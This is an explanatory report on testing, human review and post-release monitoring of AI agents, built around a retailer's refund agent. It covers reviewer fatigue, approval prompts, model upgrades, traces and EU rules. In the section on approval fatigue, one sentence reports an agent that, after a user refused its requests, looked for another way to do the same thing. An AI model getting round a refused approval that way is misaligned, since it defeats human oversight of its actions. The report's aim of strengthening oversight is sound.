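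Review worked better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which tested people who checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, with an AI tool recommending an answer for each requirement. The reviewers caught most of the tool's mistakes, and on most requirements people and tool together did better than either alone. A list of specific requirements may be easier to check than a whole program or a long record of web browsing. The retailer could copy this by asking its reviewers to check separately whether the customer owns the order, which rule applies, and whether the amount matches.

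### Fatigue and rare errors

Reviewers may also become less careful with time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed such code at least ten times. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell. The agents may have improved, since their makers updated them during the period, but the study did not measure code quality. Comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rates rose, which suggests less scrutiny but would also be a sensible response to better code.

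A visible failure seems to restore reviewers' attention only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the exact rate is unreliable.

More accurate agents could make human review less reliable. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people looking for something rare miss a larger share of it. Adding reviewers may not help much, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that checking highly accurate output can become more expensive as the remaining errors get rarer.

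This is another argument for selective review. In the earlier example, 21% of refunds in the review queue were wrong, compared with 5% of all refunds, so employees would see an error about once every five cases instead of once every 20. They would also review 100 cases a day instead of 500, which at two minutes each would take a little over three hours instead of nearly 17.

The retailer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting wrong proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect. If employees catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 72% and 88%. The planted refunds should include subtle mistakes that the agent has actually made. Planting errors also means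 reviewers encounter them more often, which may help keep them alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks and watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

Some accepted cases also need checking, because no confidence threshold catches errors the agent makes with high confidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main US food-aid programme. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that an AI system flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 24 reached it by combining this with ordinary review. With perfect correction, the numbers rose to 21 and 27. Adding ordinary review, which includes some unflagged cases, therefore helped more than perfecting the review of flagged ones.

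### Approval during the task

In the cases described so far, humans review the work after the agent has finished. That suits an audit, where the agent only delivers an opinion, but a human has to approve an irreversible action, such as a refund, before the agent takes it.

This is harder to evaluate. If an employee refuses a refund halfway through a run, the agent may question the customer again or offer store credit, and a saved run doesn't include those responses. Chatrath and colleagues note that the business has to run the agent again under each policy, with real or simulated reviewers, and they leave large tests of this kind to future work. A business therefore can't use the 29.6% and 39.2% figures to decide how often an agent should stop for approval.

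Frequent requests for approval also wear people out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files. Weak human review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had switched approvals off to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests. One had refused several requests, but the agent then looked for another way to do the same thing.

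The requests are also often hard to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show a single line of raw command text. An employee who sees only `issue_refund` and the number 8900 can't tell whether the customer was entitled to the money. A reviewer at the end of a task at least sees a finished result.

For refunds, the retailer can combine the two approaches. The agent looks up the order, finds the rule and prepares the cancellation and the payment. The harness then pauses before anything irreversible happens. If the agent's confidence is low or the amount is above $200, an employee sees the refund tool's preview and the text of the rule, and makes one decision for the whole run. If the employee approves, only two tool calls and a message remain. If the employee refuses, the harness should end the run and hand the case to that employee.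 The pause then works almost like a review at the end, so the retailer can use saved runs to choose its threshold and test it on cases it has held back.

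## Monitoring and retesting after release

A review threshold that passed its test in April was tested only with the agent, shop and customers as they were then. By December the vendor may have released a new model, a developer may have reworded the instructions, the payment provider may have renamed a field, and the retailer may have cut its return period from 30 days to 14. More customers also ask about gifts in December. Any of these changes can lower the success rate, and the retailer can't detect the drop from April's result.

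Some changes happen without any decision by the business. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning in spring 2026, set-ups that users had not touched behaved differently. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), an account of a panel discussion, names semantic drift and embedding drift as sources of serious errors in live systems. Semantic drift is a change in what words mean, as when "express" becomes the name of a coffee machine as well as a delivery option. Embedding drift can occur when a developer replaces the network that computes embeddings but leaves the old network's embeddings in the index. The similarity scores become meaningless because the two networks represent meaning differently, but the search still returns ten passages.

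### Recompute, re-score or run again

Retesting everything after every change would be wasteful. Chatrath and colleagues address this in READY, a method that chooses a review threshold and tests it on held-back cases. They tie each result to a lineage, which records the exact version of everything that produced it, including the model, harness, tools, test cases and grading software. They store assumptions, such as the cost of a review, separately, so the work needed after a change depends on what changed.

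| What changes | Example at the retailer | What the retailer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assumptions | Reviewers turn out to be right 85% of the time instead of 95% | Recompute the threshold from saved results |
| The definition of success | A promise of a payment date now counts as a failure | Re-score the saved runs, if they contain everything the new check needs |
| The agent, its surroundings or its customers | A new model, a new refund tool, a new country | Run the agent again and repeat the whole procedure |

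The first two are cheap because the agent doesn't run again, though the held-back cases still allow only one fair test of a threshold.

The shorter return period changes which refunds are correct, so the retailer has to correct the expected outcomes. It then has to run the agent again instead of just re-scoring the old runs, because the agent reads the company rules and would have acted differently with the new page in its document store.

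Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends running only the tests tied to the component that changed. This is quick and suits checks on a single part, such as whether the document store holds the current rules. It is riskier for the agent as a whole, because rewording one tool's description can change how often the model calls another. At 25 cents a run, the full set of 400 cases costs $100, so the retailer can afford to run it before each release and run only the relevant tests during development.

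### Replacing the model

Changing the model can take a single line of code, but making the application work with the new model usually takes much longer. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it was close to a change of settings.

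Of the respondents whose companies had switched models, 55% said the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45% saw performance drop and either had to rework the application or went back to the original model. These are the respondents' own assessments, and the survey had no question about why their companies had switched. A company that moved to a cheaper model may have expected some loss.

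Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and that a new one may act differently. Further training on a company's own examples doesn't carry over to a new model either, which is partly why PayPal decided to do less of it.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 95% of cases, and its vendor releases a cheaper model. The retailer should first record the exact version of the old model, the instructions, the tool schemas and the document index, so that it can restore them all. If the retailer's settings specify only "the latest model", the vendor can change the agent without warning. The retailer should then run both models on the same hidden cases, with the same starting database.

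### How many cases reveal a small decline

A fall from 95% to 92% would mean 15 more wrong refunds a day at a shop that handles 500. The number of test cases needed to detect it is roughly

n = 6.2 × V ÷ d²,

where d is the fall (0.03) and V measures how much the difference between the models varies from case to case. The factor 6.2 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally good.

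If each model gets different cases, V is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.121, and each model needs about 830 cases. If both attempt the same cases, then

V = b + c − (b − c)²,

where b is the share of cases that only the old model solves and c the share that only the new one solves. With b at 4% and c at 1%, V is 0.049, and about 340 cases are enough. Pairing helps because most cases are easy or hard for both models, and those no longer add noise.

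Suppose the retailer runs 400 cases on both models. The old model solves 380 and the new one 368. In 20 cases only one model succeeds, the old one in 16 and the new one in four. If each model were equally likely to win each of those 20 cases, the old model would win at least 16 about 0.6% of the time. Comparing only the two totals, as if they came from separate samples, would put the figure at about 4%.

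Developers can also look for patterns in the 20 disagreements. If 12 of the 16 lost cases involve orders paid with two cards, a clearer instruction may fix them. Some disagreements will be random, however, because an agent can get different results on the same case. Running the old model twice shows how often its own results differ. Pairing helps less when results are more random. If the two models disagree on 11% of cases instead of 5%, the retailer needs about 750 cases.

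A new model also needs a new review threshold. When it reports 90% confidence, its success rate may differ from the old model's at the same confidence level, so keeping the old threshold could let many more errors through even if overall accuracy hasn't changed.

### A silent trial and a small release

Test cases come from past requests, so the next step is to run the new version on current ones without letting it affect anyone. In this trial, often called a shadow run, the old agent serves the customer while the new one receives a copy of the request. The new agent may read live records, but its cancellations and refunds go to a simulated payment system. At 500 requests a day, the trial costs about $125 a day.

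Comparing the new agent with the old one works best for requests that arrive in one email. In a chat, the customer's second message responds to what the old agent wrote. If the new agent would have asked a different question, the rest of the conversation no longer fits, and the retailer can compare only the steps up to that point. The retailer must also check that its privacy terms allow it to send customers' data to the second model.

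Next, the retailer gives the new version a small share of real customers, which engineers call a canary release. At 5% of traffic, the new version handles 25 refunds a day. If its success rate had collapsed to 60%, the retailer would probably detect this within about a dozen cases, or half a day. A fall to 92% would take around 520 cases, or three weeks, to detect, even if the retailer knew immediately whether each refund was right. The retailer therefore needs the paired test to find small declines.

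The retailer should decide in advance what will make it go back to the old version. The trigger might be one duplicate payment or a set number of complaints above the usual level. Deciding afterwards is harder, because by then the team has spent weeks on the upgrade and can explain away each bad case. Runs in progress should finish on the version that started them, unless that version is causing harm, in which case employees should take them over. Going back doesn't recover money already paid, and it is possible only while the vendor still offers the old model.

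### What a trace records

Once the new version serves everyone, the retailer depends on its records. A trace is the trajectory of a real run plus the information needed to explain it. For order 4817, it would contain

- the version of the model, instructions, tools, rules and harness
- every model call and tool call, with its input, result, duration and cost
- the passages that the search returned, with their dates and ranks
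- the agent's confidence, any human approval or correction, and the message to the customer
- what happened later, such as a complaint or a reversed refund.

Teams often forget the last item because it arrives in a different system after the run has ended. Without it, the trace of a wrong refund looks the same as the trace of a right one. The first item lets the retailer find every case that a faulty version handled. Missing details also limit re-scoring. For example, if the traces stored the text of each rule without its date, the retailer can't later count every refund based on an expired rule as a failure.

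### Failures that look like success

A silent failure is a wrong result that produces no error message. Thoughtworks describes one at a healthcare analytics company whose agent turned questions into database queries. A clinical reviewer asked for hospital readmission rates since January 2024 among heart failure patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US health programme for older people. The agent returned a plausible number, but the reviewer noticed that it included people in ordinary Medicare, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes and started a year too early.

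The company's test had missed all three errors because it checked only that the query ran and the output looked plausible. Thoughtworks concludes that testers must check each layer of the system as well as the final answer. Comparing the output with a known correct number would probably have caught this failure too, but it wouldn't have shown that one team's list of codes was out of date. The refund agent could similarly pay $89 under the old 30-day rule without anyone noticing.

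No single signal reveals every such failure.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes again about the same order | A missing refund or a false promise | Overpayments, which few customers report |
| Someone reverses a refund | A duplicate or mistaken payment | Errors that nobody questions |
| Software compares each day's refunds with cancelled orders | A refund without a cancellation, or a cancellation without a refund | The right amount under the wrong rule |
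| More searches find nothing, or more cases fall below the confidence threshold | A change in customers' requests or in the documents | Errors the agent makes confidently |
| Experts review a random sample | Any kind of error | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |

The first two signals are easy to collect but one-sided. Customers complain when they get too little, so a retailer that relied on these signals could gradually make its agent too generous. A random sample that includes accepted cases corrects for this. If experts check 20 refunds a day and make no mistakes, they will need about 19 days to notice a fall in the agent's accuracy from a well-established 95% to 92%. Only about a quarter of the 157 enterprises in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) ran real-time quality checks on live traffic.

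### Turning failures into tests

A failure in service shows that the test set lacked something. The retailer turns the 30-day refund into a test case, built in the same way as the original ones, and runs the current agent to confirm that it still fails. After fixing the problem, developers rerun the new case and the rest of the set to check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else. Thoughtworks also advises them to look for the same weakness elsewhere, since other expired rules may still be in the index too.

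An agent's outputs are random, so a mistake can slip through again even with this loop, and Thoughtworks is too optimistic in writing that the same pattern never slips through twice. If the agent still makes the mistake in 20% of runs, a single retest will pass 80% of the time, and ten retests will all pass about 11% of the time. The retailer should therefore repeat the case and vary its wording.

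A company should also keep test cases drawn from past failures separate from the random sample it uses to estimate the agent's success rate. These cases are harder than ordinary work at first and become too easy as developers fix each failure, so the agent's score on them is a poor estimate of how well it will serve the next 500 customers.

### Results that nobody acts on

A team that finds a failure may not be able to fix it. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). The practitioners' products included a healthcare transcription system, a tool for analysing legal documents and several chatbots. Seventeen of them had trouble turning test results into improvements.

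The results were often too vague to act on. One team agreed with a tester that its chatbot was patronising, but nobody could tell whether to change its instructions, its persona or the length of its replies. Specific results could be just as hard to use. A low score might come from the model, the search, the wording of the instructions or a combination of them, and finding the cause required a new set of tests. Teams also failed to agree on what a bad score would mean. At one company, an employee asked what would happen if the documents supported only half of an answer's content. The developers said only that they would watch for trends, and nobody answered when the employee asked whether they would withdraw the product.

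Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies. Before building a component, the team writes down how it is likely to fail, how anyone would notice, and what they could adjust. During development, the team logs what each change did. When a test fails, it changes one thing at a time. The researchers based these recommendations on teams that seemed to manage better, but did not test whether the recommendations work. The interviews also rely on self-reports, and the researchers recruited participants through professional networks and conferences, so teams that had given up on formal testing may be missing.

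The researchers argue that the problem is largely inherent in language models, because parts interact unpredictably and people disagree about what a good answer is. Their argument is more convincing for a creative-writing assistant than for a refund agent. A database check shows that the agent paid $89 twice, and the trace shows whether the second payment followed a timeout. Interactions are still difficult to test, however. According to Marshall, Box now tests models and harnesses in combination, because a model that does badly with the old instructions may do well with new ones. Changing one thing at a time could miss that. The retailer can test the old and new models with both sets of instructions, which takes four sets of runs instead of two.

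### Releasing changes on automated tests alone

Some companies release changes once they pass automated tests, without a person checking them. VentureBeat asked about this practice in surveys in three consecutive months of 2026. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives the size of the July sample.

| Survey | Respondents | Allow it or are building towards it | Of whom |
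|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 66% | Apparently all respondents |
| July | 108 | 75% | Those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents |
| August | 140 | 56% | Those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents |
| August | 140 | 47% | All respondents |

The 56% combines 32% who already let some low-risk changes go live this way and 24% who were building towards it. The July and August groups were separate groups of volunteers. If they had been random samples, the fall of 19 points would have a margin of error of at least 12 points either way, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. According to Plumb, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways too.

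The headlines show why it is risky to read a trend into two such surveys. In August, after the July results, Renascence wrote that companies were racing to remove human checks. In October, after the August results, Plumb wrote that companies were becoming more hesitant. The more stable finding is that tests miss problems. About half of the respondents in June and July reported a feature that had passed internal tests and then failed customers. The August figure was 61%, but part of the rise may come from leaving out organisations that don't test before release.

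The retailer could release a corrected typo in a help page automatically after the tests pass. A new model or a change to the refund tool needs an employee to read the failed test cases and decide whether to release it, since an overall pass rate of 95% can hide a new kind of failure.

### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses in this category. An agent that handles refunds for coffee machines is very unlikely to qualify, but one that ranks the retailer's job applicants or assesses customers' creditworthiness probably would.

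These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and the law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay was to let companies see the technical standards before the duties apply. Work on the European standards continues, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

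Once the rules apply, Article 26 of the Act will require a business that uses a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The business must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design it for logging and human oversight and keep monitoring it after sale. A substantial modification, which can include an upgrade, requires a new assessment of whether the system complies.

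The duties for the refund agent are lighter, but some already apply. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required that people dealing directly with an AI system be able to learn that they are doing so, unless it is obvious. Providers have also had to mark AI-generated content since 2 December, the postponed date given by VdA. A retailer that builds its own agent may count as the provider under both rules.

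In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It calls for monitoring after release, ways for users to appeal or override a result, and plans for responding to incidents, managing changes and retiring the system. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, with early consultations on agents' security and on how they identify themselves and obtain permission to act.

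Keeping every trace forever would create a legal problem, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, bars businesses from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A trace of order 4817 contains a customer's name, address and messages. The retailer could keep full traces for as long as customers can dispute a refund, then remove the personal details and keep the versions, actions and outcomes to compare with later releases.
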